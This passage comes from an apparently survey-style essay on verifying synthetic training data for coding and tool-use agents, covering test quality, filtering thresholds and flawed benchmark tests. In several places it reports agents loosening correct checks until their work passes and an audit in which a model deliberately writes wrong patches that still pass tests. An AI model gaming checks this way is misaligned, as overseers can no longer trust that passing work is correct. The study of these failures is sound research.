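### From a task to a training example

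Four teacher models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempt every accepted task in each of two harnesses, DeepAgents and OpenCode. Code checks that the trajectory earned full credit, ended normally, has a well-formed record of tool calls, and shows that the agent opened the required skills. A language model then reads the whole trajectory and looks for evidence that the agent consulted each skill before the step it should guide, did something differently because of it, and applied it correctly. An agent that opens the sales-report procedure after computing the total fails this check, even if the total is right.

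If a trajectory fails, the pipeline discards it and restarts the teacher in a new session, with no information about the earlier attempt, its score or why it was rejected.

This seems wasteful, especially as the repair model gets detailed feedback. But the student never sees the repair work, whereas it learns to imitate everything the teacher writes in a trajectory. Imagine that the teacher's second attempt began with a note that its total for March was 1,200 too high. It could subtract 1,200 and pass. A note that it had ignored the skill might lead it to open the file just for show. The student would then learn to rely on hints from a hidden evaluator, and it will get no such hints on a real job. The blind retry prevents this. (Test feedback was harmless for the agent that repaired the date function, because it ran the tests with its own tools and could do the same on its next job.)

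The pipeline still samples until something passes, though, so each retry gives a wrong trajectory another chance to get through.

The pipeline produced 4,000 accepted tasks from 2,000 skills: 1,520 with one skill, 1,295 with two and 1,185 with three. Four teachers and two harnesses make eight combinations per task, or 32,000 in total. The pipeline obtained a passing trajectory for 27,164 of them, about 85%. The share was 89% in DeepAgents and 81% in OpenCode.

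The 85% is the share of combinations that succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so the pass rate of a single attempt was probably lower. It also excludes the task packages that the pipeline abandoned. The trajectories come from only 4,000 tasks, an average of nearly seven per task, so one faulty evaluator can put as many as eight wrong examples into the dataset.

A bigger worry is that most of the pipeline depends on one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It selected the skills, wrote and repaired the tasks, ran the paired test, reviewed the packages and judged the trajectories, and it was also one of the teachers. Only the difficulty gate relied on a different model, so an error that DeepSeek V4 Pro makes consistently could pass every other gate. The gates clearly still help, since Tan and colleagues found that training on comparable data without verification or repair made the student worse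 than no training.

Generating tasks this way can be cheap. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports a cost of $113.66 to generate command-line tasks from 136 starting environments. The pipeline accepted 105 of them, which works out to about $1.08 per accepted task.

### Running the tools before writing the request

SKT writes the request first and then looks for evidence that an agent can fulfil it. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. Its pipeline runs a sequence of tools, and a model writes a matching request only after the sequence has worked.

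A model first catalogues the tools, recording the inputs each one takes, what it returns and which values exist in the data. It then drafts an abstract workflow, for example "identify something, retrieve data about it, analyse the data". A search program fills each step with a specific tool and backtracks whenever a tool needs an input that no earlier step provides. The resulting sequence might match a company name, retrieve the company's financial statement and calculate growth. The pipeline then picks a real company and year, runs the tools, and drops the sequence if any call fails or returns nothing usable.

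A language model then checks the surviving record for consistency. If the record passes, the model writes three requests for the same sequence, with a reference answer and an explanation of the steps. One request spells out the operation, another leaves some details to be inferred, and the third gives only a broad goal.

The pipeline obtained 2,587 valid sequences and 616 invalid ones (a success rate of 81%) from 676 workflows in finance, research planning, supply chains and music search. With three requests for each valid sequence, there were 7,761 tasks.

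None of these tasks requires data that doesn't exist or a tool the agent lacks. But the consistency check runs before the request is written, so it can't establish that the request fits the sequence. If the sequence calculated revenue growth and the broadest request is for an account of how the company is doing, a good answer could use quite different tools and numbers. The model that drafted the workflow also checks the sequence.

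Ouajdi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 of these examples and tested them on 200 held-out tasks from the same pipeline. A model with 9 billion parameters gave a final answer on 86% of the tasks, up from 53.5%. However, it reproduced only 8.3% of the numbers in the reference answers, compared with 5.9% before, a difference within the margin of error. These scores may be low partly because the numbers had to be in the same order as in the reference. Requests that fit more than one answer would also lower the scores.

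Those figures are for a student that learned only from the tool calls and final answers. When training also included the explanations, the share of tasks with a final answer fell to 17.5%. One possible reason is that the model wrote the explanations after the tools had run, when it had results that an agent doesn't yet have when choosing its next step.

The obvious remedy is to give the finished request to an agent and check whether it reaches the expected result. The *CrossEnv* pipeline, which also runs its reference actions before it writes the instruction, does this by using its five agent attempts to test whether the instruction is good enough. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model for scientific work, describes a similar process. Its pipeline explores workflows by random walks, derives an instruction and a verification script from each, and keeps only the samples that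 pass when replayed from the start. Teacher agents then attempt the tasks, and their trajectories must pass the same checks.

When a conventional program can solve a problem, the pipeline in *AgentOmnia* (2026) can run that program while building the task and base the evaluation on its verified result. The answer then doesn't depend on a language model's reasoning, although the model still has to describe the problem correctly.

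### Choosing the best of many generated tests

SKT and the execution-first pipelines all check their tests against a worked solution. *EvoSyn* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with problems for which a model can write tests without knowing a correct solution. For each new problem, the model writes 16 candidate solutions and 16 candidate test suites, any of which may be wrong. The pipeline runs every solution against every suite, for a total of 256 runs, and must then pick the best suite from the resulting grid of passes and failures.

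Ranking suites by how many solutions pass them would put a suite that accepts everything first. The best rule they found first scores each solution by the share of suites it passes. It then scores each suite by the average score of the solutions that pass it minus the average score of those that fail it. If those averages are 0.8 and 0.3, the suite scores 0.5. A suite that passes and fails solutions at random would score roughly zero.

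Du and colleagues used a language model to develop this rule. They gave the model a crude starting rule and a set of seed problems with human-written tests, then had it propose variations over 20 rounds. A rule succeeds on a seed problem if the solution it ranks highest passes the human-written tests, and if its top-ranked test suite gives the same verdicts as those tests on the solutions it ranks highest and lowest. A rule's fitness is the share of seed problems on which it succeeds, and good rules become the starting point for further variations. The pipeline generates problems, solutions and tests together, and this process evolves the rule for choosing among them.

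The starting rule succeeded on 48% of the seed problems, and the best evolved rule did more than ten percentage points better. Even so, the best rule probably still picks a poor suite or a wrong solution on a large share of problems. It also relies on the majority, so if most of the 16 solutions are based on the same misreading of a problem, suites with that misreading will score well, and a new problem has no human tests to expose the mistake.

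The pipeline also drops problems where the tests produce no difference in ranking. Du and colleagues inspected 25 problems that only this step had removed and found nearly all of them too simple to be useful. Overall, the filtering left just over 200 usable problems out of 1,250 generated. This took some 320,000 test runs, because each problem had 16 solutions and 16 test suites.

Du and colleagues tested whether the choice of suite matters by training models with reinforcement learning on the same 231 problems, using either the chosen suite or a random one of the 16 as the verifier. The table shows the models' accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems.

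| Model | Before training | Trained with a random suite | Trained with the chosen suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.0% | 19.9% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 21.1% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11.1% | 15.7% |

The problems were identical, so the difference of two to five points between the last two columns comes from the tests. Even random suites helped a good deal, so the model's average test suite was useful.

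A second experiment, on operating-system tasks, had more striking results that are harder to interpret. Students trained on 673 generated tasks scored between 38% and 45%, while their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 30%. However, the pipeline had used the 129 evaluation tasks as seeds, showing them to the model as examples when it generated new tasks, so the students had practised on tasks modelled on the test. Students trained with random suites had the same advantage but scored only 22% to 36%, so the evidence that choosing the suite helps is stronger than the evidence that the students surpassed their teacher.

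### What developers disclose about their own pipelines

Companies that train large models use similar methods. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that an agent built 1,827 task environments, each with its own tools. For every task, the agent wrote a solution and a verification function. If the solution failed, the agent changed one or the other until the solution passed, then made the task harder and updated both. A pass reached this way is weak evidence that the solution and the check are correct, because the agent can get it by loosening a check that was right. SKT's repair model could do the same, but the loosened check would still have to pass the paired runs and the difficulty gate.

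*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that training after pretraining was largely the same as for V3.2. DeepSeek uses rules or test cases to grade tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, it writes rubrics and uses the model being trained as the judge, so the model learns to produce answers and grade them at the same time. DeepSeek considers the scores highly robust, but a model that grades its own work may miss the kinds of errors it makes. One cluster runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once and logs every command with its result, so engineers can trace where a change came from or replay a whole session. The report's sections on this stage of training don't give the number of agent tasks or the share of trajectories that the checks rejected.

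The report on the next model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), attributes all substantive changes in this stage to the data pipeline rather than to new training algorithms. The developers built large automated pipelines to generate data and environments, and gradually increased the number of tasks and rollouts in reinforcement learning.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes over 10,000 software environments that its developers built from real bug reports and their fixes in nine programming languages, each with fail-to-pass and regression tests. The developers also generated thousands of command-line tasks. One agent writes each task, and another revises it against a human-written rubric that covers whether the tests match the description and whether an agent could exploit a shortcut. More than 90% of these environments could be built successfully,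 but that figure doesn't measure how many of the tests are correct. For tasks based on web pages, a single agent writes the task, runs a validation script on it, and revises it until it passes.

Questions for search agents go through a stricter filter. The pipeline drops a question if a model without tools answers it correctly in at least one of eight attempts, since an agent could then answer from memory. It also drops questions that an early agent can solve in a few steps. A verification agent then compares the stored answer and the early agent's answers with the evidence, and rejects questions with more than one correct answer, inconsistent evidence or a wrong stored answer.

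The GLM-5 developers also train on imperfect trajectories. They keep the mistakes in the record but exclude them from the training objective, so the student has the error as context and learns only from the recovery. In reinforcement learning, they leave out attempts that failed because the environment crashed, which would otherwise count against the model.

Working environments take effort to build, so some developers reuse them. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes making new coding tasks from verified environments by changing the assignment, introducing faults or making the task harder.

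These disclosures rarely compare the verifiers with human judgement. GLM-5's developers did so for their in-house benchmark of web interfaces, where an agent operates the finished page and decides whether each requirement is met. The agent agreed with human experts on 94% of 130 requirements. The developers give no such figure for the checks on their training tasks.

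## How often are machine-written tests wrong, and how strict should they be?

When a model writes both the solutions and the tests that select among them, the quality of the tests limits the quality of the training data. Solutions with bugs that no test catches enter the dataset, and faulty tests exclude some correct solutions. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) call this limit the "verification ceiling" in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*.

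They write the filter as a rule with one adjustable number. For a problem p, a teacher model generates a set S of candidate solutions and a suite T of tests. V(s; T) is the fraction of those tests that a solution s passes. Over all problems, the dataset D collects the pairs

D = {(p, s) : s ∈ S, V(s; T) ≥ τ}

The threshold τ (tau) is normally 1, so a single failed test excludes a solution. At τ = 0.7, a solution that passes seven of ten tests is included.

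Suppose a model writes ten tests for the function that counts the days between two dates, and one of them wrongly expects 1 day between 28 February and 1 March 2024. At τ = 1, this test excludes every correct solution, and further attempts don't help. A solution that ignores leap years passes if none of the other nine tests covers leap years. At τ = 0.7, the correct solutions pass, but so does the wrong one.

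### Generated tests compared with expert judgement

To see how good machine-written tests are, Gureja and colleagues took 300 Python samples from their own pipeline, 200 that had passed the generated tests and 100 that had failed. Junior programmers judged whether each test suite was correct and complete, then wrote further tests for edge cases and error handling. Two senior programmers reviewed and extended that work. Of the suites, 21% were both correct and complete, 53.6% were correct but left part of the problem untested, and about a quarter were wrong.

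The generated tests judged solutions less reliably than those figures suggest. Of the solutions that failed them, 49% passed the tests the junior programmers wrote. Cohen's kappa between the verdicts of the generated tests and the expert tests was 0.07, hardly better than chance, whereas it was 0.77 between the junior and senior programmers' tests. Excluding the faulty suites raised the kappa for the generated tests only to 0.09, so gaps in coverage caused much of the disagreement.

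If we assume that the 49% and the kappa of 0.07 come from the same expert tests, we can roughly estimate that about 57% of the solutions that passed the generated tests also passed the experts' tests. A pass would then multiply the odds that a solution is good by only about 1.1, compared with 4.5 for the verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2.

The teacher wrote these suites, the simplest in the study, from the problem description alone. The experts may also have been too strict, because a test of error handling can fail a solution for mishandling an input the problem never mentions.

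Other studies also find high error rates. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) finds that 56% to 59% of generated unit tests pass on average, and that only 40–50% are usable. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write extra tests for 11 software tasks with weak test suites. Rajan then ran each test on the reference solution, which was the fix adopted by the project's developers. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed on that solution. One test required a function that escapes HTML to unescape it. Others imported a module incorrectly or relied on a default value that the tested function doesn't have.

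An LLM judge did not catch these mistakes. Rajan re-ran eight tests the judge had approved, and six failed on the reference solution. The judge had reasoned correctly about what each test would check if it worked, but missed that it didn't work.

Generated checks can be far more accurate when the condition being checked is simple to state. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model wrote a small program for each mathematical statement to check whether proposed counterexamples were valid. One of the researchers independently judged 177 proposals and agreed with the programs on 97.7% of them. Of the 101 proposals the programs accepted, 99 were valid. Checking a counterexample means testing a single object against stated conditions, while writing tests for a program requires anticipating how the whole program should behave on inputs the description may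 not cover.

### What stricter filtering does to the student

For each filtering rule, Gureja and colleagues then fine-tuned the same base model, Cohere's Command 7B, on 70,000 synthetic coding examples chosen under that rule. Every training mixture also included the same 70,000 examples from public programming collections and a small share of non-code tasks. They ran each condition with three random seeds and measured pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt, across six coding benchmarks.

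They compared three ways of writing tests. For minimal suites, the teacher saw only the problem and had to write at least three tests. For structured suites it also saw a candidate solution and the existing tests, and aimed for about eight tests that covered edge cases and neglected parts of the code. For contrastive suites it saw several candidate solutions and wrote tests meant to expose faults in them. With τ = 1 throughout, structured suites gave a student about 3 points better than minimal ones, and contrastive suites added another point. The best student was 7 points above the base model. (The richer suites also contained more tests, so this comparison doesn't isolate their quality.)

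Adding a second test of the same kind for each problem raised the score by about 3 points over a single test, but students trained on data that had to pass three or four tests did worse. This may be because each extra test removed a larger share of the hard problems, as rated by a model. A teacher is more likely to write a faulty test when the problem is hard, and one faulty test is enough to exclude every correct solution to that problem.

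Losing those problems hurts the student model's performance. In a separate experiment, a student trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems beat one trained on 20% hard and 40% easy problems by 6 points. The other 40% of each dataset was medium problems. Both datasets used a threshold of only 0.6, so many of the solutions had failed some of their tests.

Lowering the threshold τ is one way to keep hard problems. In most programming languages, student models did best with τ between 0.6 and 0.8 and worse at τ = 1. But the effect depended on the test suite. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, lowering τ from 1 to 0.7 reduced scores by half a point with minimal suites and raised them by one point with structured suites.

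In a simple model of how this can happen, each test has an independent 10% chance of rejecting a correct solution and a 50% chance of catching a wrong one.

| Suite and rule | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tests, all must pass | 73% | 13% |
| 3 tests, 2 must pass | 97% | 50% |
| 8 tests, all must pass | 43% | 0.4% |
| 8 tests, 6 must pass | 96% | 14% |

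With three tests, the looser rule lets in four times as many wrong solutions. With eight tests, requiring six keeps out wrong solutions about as well as the strict three-test rule does, and it accepts 96% of the correct ones instead of 73%. Requiring all eight gives by far the cleanest data, but it throws away more than half of the correct solutions. (The experiment itself loosened the smallest suites very little. Two passes out of three is 0.67, so τ = 0.7 still demands all three.)

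Correctness still matters, even if a looser threshold helps. Gureja and colleagues trained students on the same 41,000 problems, using either solutions that passed 85% of their tests on average or solutions that passed 5%. Students trained on the better solutions scored 3 points higher. This shows that nearly useless code makes poor training data, but it provides little evidence about solutions that fail one test out of eight.

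The results suggest that filtering helps the student by removing bad solutions but hurts it by removing hard problems. Going from one test to two mostly removes bad solutions. Beyond two, the loss of hard problems outweighs the gain. A richer suite with a threshold of about 0.7 works better because a correct solution can fail a faulty test and still be kept, while code that fails most of the other tests is rejected.

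When GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked solutions by reading them, without running any tests, the resulting student model did about as well as one trained with structured test suites, though only about a third of the selected data overlapped. Using three models instead of one to write the tests raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, lowered them by 1 in Python, and made almost no change in JavaScript. Training on two or five solutions per problem beat training on one, even though those solutions passed only half of their tests on average.

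The study has limits that matter when setting a threshold. It used a single small model and only SFT, so the best value of τ could differ for a larger student. In reinforcement learning, a faulty test would also penalise the correct attempts it rejects. Every condition had the same number of synthetic examples, whereas a developer with a fixed budget would end up with less data under stricter filtering. With three seeds per condition, the one-point differences are much less certain than the six-point gap between hard and easy problems. The lowest threshold was 0.1, so the study doesn't show how much any of these filters improves on no filter.

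### Filters that did not help

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts* on how to build open datasets for reasoning models, and one of them compared filtered with unfiltered data. GPT-4o-mini wrote a unit test for each Python answer in a pool of 45,000 questions and answers. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 examples whose Python answers had passed, and another on 16,000 drawn at random.

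| Benchmark | Trained on answers that passed | Trained on a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| CodeElo | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| CodeForces | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The random sample did better on all three. Guha and colleagues conclude only that the filter brought no improvement, which is sensible because they give no margins of error. The filter was also very crude. A small model wrote one test per answer, and any answer that failed its test was removed. The filter kept all answers in other languages, so it changed the mix of languages as well as the share of correct code.

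Their other experiments suggest that a weak test writer may not be the only problem. For mathematics, they generated 63,200 answers and compared several ways of choosing half of them. Training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6 across eight benchmarks, compared with 40.0 for a half that a GPT model had checked for correctness and 41.9 for all the answers. Some filters did slightly better than a random choice for code and science, but none beat using all the answers by enough to justify the smaller dataset. They did not filter the answers in their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

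The effect of removing wrong answers differed with the size of the student. OpenThoughts-114K, an earlier dataset from the same project, was filtered with answer matching and unit tests. When Guha and colleagues trained on a version without this verification, a 7B student scored 45.0, up from 41.9 with it, while a 32B student scored 62.1, down from 64.5. Perhaps a small student mainly learns the style of long reasoning, which wrong answers also contain, and a larger one learns more from whether the answer is right. One comparison at each size can't establish that, but the difference is a good reason not to apply results from 7B models to much larger ones.

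Verification can also remove questions that it cannot grade. The project's number-matching check was unreliable on questions that ask for a proof, but dropping these questions lowered the 7B student's average from 41.9 to 39.4.

These results are compatible with the 3-point gain that Gureja and colleagues found, because their comparison kept the problems fixed and used failing solutions that were almost entirely broken. An ordinary filter changes which problems remain, and many of the answers it removes come from a capable teacher and are right or nearly right. Losing those answers can easily hurt the trained model more than removing the bad ones helps it.

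### Weak tests in software benchmarks

Human-written tests have similar faults. This matters for training because many pipelines, including R2E-Gym, reuse tests from real software projects. Developers usually wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix and didn't need to account for every patch an agent might write. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, has received the most scrutiny. Three software engineers screened each task before its release.

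Rajan's audit measured how easily wrong patches pass the tests by having Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that were meant to be incorrect and still pass. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model could use the logs of failed attempts to try again, it succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks (about 29%). On R2E-Gym, where it had one attempt per task, it succeeded on 4 of 16 (25%). Because the samples are small, the true rates could plausibly range from about 18% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified and 10% to 49% on R2E-Gym. The SWE-bench Verified tasks also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Rajan counted an attack as successful if the tests passed, so the figures assume that the patches were in fact wrong.

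A model that tries to fool the tests is a harsher check on them than an agent that tries to solve the task, so Rajan looked at 134 published sets of results on the same 49 tasks. Among tasks that engineers had rated equally difficult, the systems scored 14 percentage points higher where the tests were weak. The reported margin of error, about 2 points either way, is too small. Only 14 of the tasks had weak tests, and adding more systems does not make up for that.

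*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence from ordinary agents. For each fix, its pipeline looks for related code that the existing tests never run and writes tests for it. A model then writes plausible but wrong patches that still pass, and the pipeline adds tests to catch them. In one task, Django had to give another program a database password as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other values. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

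*SWE-Proof* (2026) used a model to search for tests that an agent's patch fails and the reference patch passes. The model found such a test for 26.8% of the patches that had passed every official test. Some of these patches may still be acceptable, because two good fixes can behave differently where the task leaves a choice open. Even so, a developer who filters such agents' patches with the official tests should expect roughly a fifth of the accepted patches to be wrong.

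Other tests have the same weakness. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written checks, 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks to the reference patch after the auditors removed one block of its changes. In another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, a solution passed with random numbers in place of its patients' survival times. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents wrote new tests for problems from the programming-contest site AtCoder and found bugs in submissions that the site's hidden tests had accepted.

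### Tests that reject correct code

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. One suite imported a function called get_annotation, so any fix that didn't use that name failed before the tests could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

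The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing. Those faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A concentration of faulty tests among the failures is expected, as the earlier verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 shows. If 300 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it rejects 30 correct attempts and 560 wrong ones, so 5% of its rejections are mistakes. If 950 are correct, it rejects 95 correct attempts and 40 wrong ones, so 70% of its rejections are mistakes. Overly strict tests therefore matter more as the model improves.

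Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two LLM judges to look for overly strict tests across whole benchmarks. The judges read each task's description and tests and decided whether every reasonable fix would pass. The pair flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests human audits had found too strict, and 4% of those known to have sound tests. They then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. On Verified, the 30 best agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

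The flagged tasks might also be harder, so that gap doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then re-graded 2,186 failed patches, and 61% passed. As a control, they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches there passed. Loosening tests lets some patches through even on unflagged tasks, but overly strict tests probably account for a good part of the 61%. If all the patches in that 61% were correct, the leading agents' scores would rise by up to 12 percentage points.

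Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out in a leaderboard score, but not in a training set, where the student model still learns to imitate the wrong patches and the correct ones that the filter removed are still missing.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. The figure was 27.4% from an agent pipeline with a final human check, and 34.1% from a separate review by engineers. The engineers found inadequate test coverage in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice as often as the agents did.

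*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) went further and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. For 223 of those 480, the only task-specific change was to files that run the tests or read their results, so the total overstates how many tasks had bad tests. Unstated requirements affected 141 tasks, and tests that missed part of the change affected 34. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which suggests that very few still require something an agent can't work out.

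### Making tests stricter without making them unfair

For repairs to existing software, developers have to correct the individual tests rather than lower the threshold. Suppose a task has two tests for the bug and 50 regression tests that passed before the fix. An agent that changes nothing passes 50 of 52, or 96%, and its attempt would enter the dataset at τ = 0.8. The thresholds that worked for Gureja and colleagues suited short, self-contained problems where most tests check the requested behaviour.

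New tests should at least accept the reference solution, and checking this takes little compute. Relying on the LLM judge alone, Rajan counted 10 of the 11 weak tasks as repaired by new tests. Discarding tests that failed on the reference solution cut the count to 3. Letting the model try again after each discarded test raised it to 9, for $3.60 in model fees. The wording of the retry request made no difference.

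A test can accept the reference solution and still be too strict, because the reference is only one of many correct fixes. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues had a model rewrite tests tied to the reference patch to make them more general. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews such methods and notes that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and still found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of that patch. They revised or removed those tests.

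Checking tests against several different correct solutions gives better protection, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops generated tests that reject known correct solutions. On some problems, dropping those tests let incorrect solutions pass again. The pipeline therefore runs the remaining tests on both correct and incorrect solutions, and discards the whole problem if the tests don't distinguish between them.

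*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a similar rule to SWE-Gym, a set of software tasks for training agents. Models look for passing patches that are wrong, and must support each one they flag with an input on which the patch misbehaves. That input becomes a new test only if the reference patch and every patch that wasn't flagged still pass. This produced 493 extra tests for 143 tasks. Two of the researchers then re-examined 15 of the flagged patches without seeing the verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were, so some of the new tests may reject acceptable code.

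When a test enforces a reasonable requirement that the task doesn't state, a developer can also keep the test and add the requirement to the task. Dan and colleagues did this for 119 tasks, mostly by stating an exact value, name or order that the tests already enforced. If a test depended on how the reference patch was written, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch then wrote a solution from the revised text, and they kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

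## Does discarding failed trajectories produce a better agent?

A model can learn little from a short program that fails its tests. It may learn more from an agent's failed trajectory, which can contain forty sensible commands and one mistake, and which also records how the agent explored the files, read error messages and changed its plan. Six projects published in 2026 offer conflicting evidence on whether developers should discard such trajectories.

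### Results for and against filtering

The clearest result in favour of verification comes from SKT, a pipeline that puts each generated task through three checks before it collects trajectories. Tan and colleagues made a comparable set of tasks and trajectories with all verification and repair switched off. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on each set and ran both resulting models four times on four benchmarks of skill use. On every benchmark, verified data raised the average score and unverified data lowered it, leaving the two models between 11.91 and 24.61 points apart. On AgentSkillOS-Bench, where agents produce documents, videos and other files, verified data brought a fairly small gain, from 79.6 to 84.7. Since the gap there was at least 11.91 points, unverified data must have lowered the score by at least 6.8.

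*Meta-Task* (Pan, He et al., 2026) also found that more checking helped. In its pipeline, an agent writes each command-line task inside a container and must run its own solution and tests there before submitting the task. A teacher model then made 14,040 attempts, and 5,004 passed the tests. An LLM judge read the passing trajectories and removed over a third of them, either because a file had given away the solution or because the run was too short to teach much, leaving 3,221 examples. Adding the judge raised the student's score by 3.3 points, even though it left fewer training examples. Training on the final dataset raised Qwen3-32B's score from 4.1% to 31.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 human-verified command-line tasks such as compiling software and configuring systems. Because the judge only chose among runs that had passed, the 3.3-point gain is evidence that passing the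 tests is not enough, but it doesn't measure the value of failed runs.

Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA got the opposite result on the same benchmark. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt a large collection of generated tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the trajectories. Qwen3-8B scored 2.5% before training and 12.4% after training on all 264,207 trajectories. Training on only the 83,448 that passed their tests gave 5.06%, and training on the 104,603 in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had finished its work, whether or not it passed, gave 6.74%. The gap between 12.4% and 5.06% is between six and seven tasks out of 89, which the reported margins of about two points on each score don't easily explain.

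*Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2026) used the same teacher and benchmark with a much smaller dataset of 5,723 tasks, each with one trajectory. Qwen3-8B scored 15.7% after training on all the trajectories and 10.1% after training on only the roughly 2,300 successful ones. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 21.3% and 15.7%, respectively.

Filtering made less difference in an experiment by Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used recorded agent runs to rebuild the project folders in which the agents had worked. A stronger model then wrote new tasks for these folders, solved them, and wrote the tests. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B scored 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark. For tasks within a single project, training on all 35,100 trajectories raised the score to 56.0%, and training on only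 the 25,400 that passed the tests raised it to 56.4%. Other tasks required the agent to study one project and reproduce one of its features in another. For these, training on all 7,100 trajectories raised the score to 53.2%, and training on only the 3,500 that passed raised it to 55.4%.

The teacher solved 72% of the single-project tasks on its first attempt but only 49% of the two-project ones. The unfiltered data for the harder tasks therefore contained a much larger share of failures, which may be why removing them helped more. The gain of 2.2 points is uncertain. Each score is an average of six runs, and individual runs varied by two to three points, so the gain is about one and a half times its standard error.

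### Comparing two patches instead of running tests

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, did without tests altogether. Their pipeline can therefore generate training data from any codebase, including one with no test suite. It runs the teacher twice:

1. The teacher receives a randomly chosen function and a vague statement that it has a certain kind of bug, drawn from a list of 51. It explores the code and makes a change, which gives the first patch, P₁.
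2. The teacher turns this trajectory into a description of the change, written like a request that a software developer might receive.
3. In a new rollout, the teacher sees only the description and the original code, and tries to make the same change. This gives the second patch, P₂.
4. A program compares the two patches line by line.

The score is the share of the first patch's changes that also appear in the second:

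r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

If the first patch changes four lines of the function that counts the days between two dates, and the second patch makes three of the same changes, then r is 0.75. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified if r is 1, soft-verified if r is between 0 and 1, and unverified if r is 0.

This score measures agreement between two attempts by the same model. If the first patch is wrong, a second patch that repeats the mistake gets a perfect score. Extra changes in the second patch don't lower the score, even if they break something. A correct patch can get 0 if it is written differently from the first. Shen and colleagues found a very strong correlation between line overlap and test results across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified. But each evaluation averages over many problems, so the correlation shows that overlap can rank agents and is weaker evidence that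 it can identify which single patches are correct.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on second-rollout trajectories, with r thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and compared the resulting models at several dataset sizes of up to 7,400 examples. All the thresholds gave similar scores on SWE-bench Verified. Unverified trajectories from the first rollout did about as well.

A statistical test of the differences between thresholds gave p = .066, meaning that if the threshold had no effect, differences at least this large would turn up in 6.6% of such experiments. That misses the usual 5% cut-off, but it doesn't show that the thresholds are equally good. With only three runs per condition, the test could easily miss a real difference of a point or two. The estimated effect was also large, with the threshold accounting for about half of the variation in how the runs ranked. Shen and colleagues regard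 a difference of more than twice the usual variation between runs as probably real. They put this difference at two to three times that variation, yet they take the result as confirmation that there is no difference.

Even if filtering affects an agent's performance, strict filtering may not be better. One research team judged completely unverified trajectories to be at least as good as verified ones and trained its final model on them. That model solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified.

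| Study | Student and benchmark | Less filtering | More filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, four skill benchmarks | Below the original model on all four | 11.91 to 24.61 points higher |
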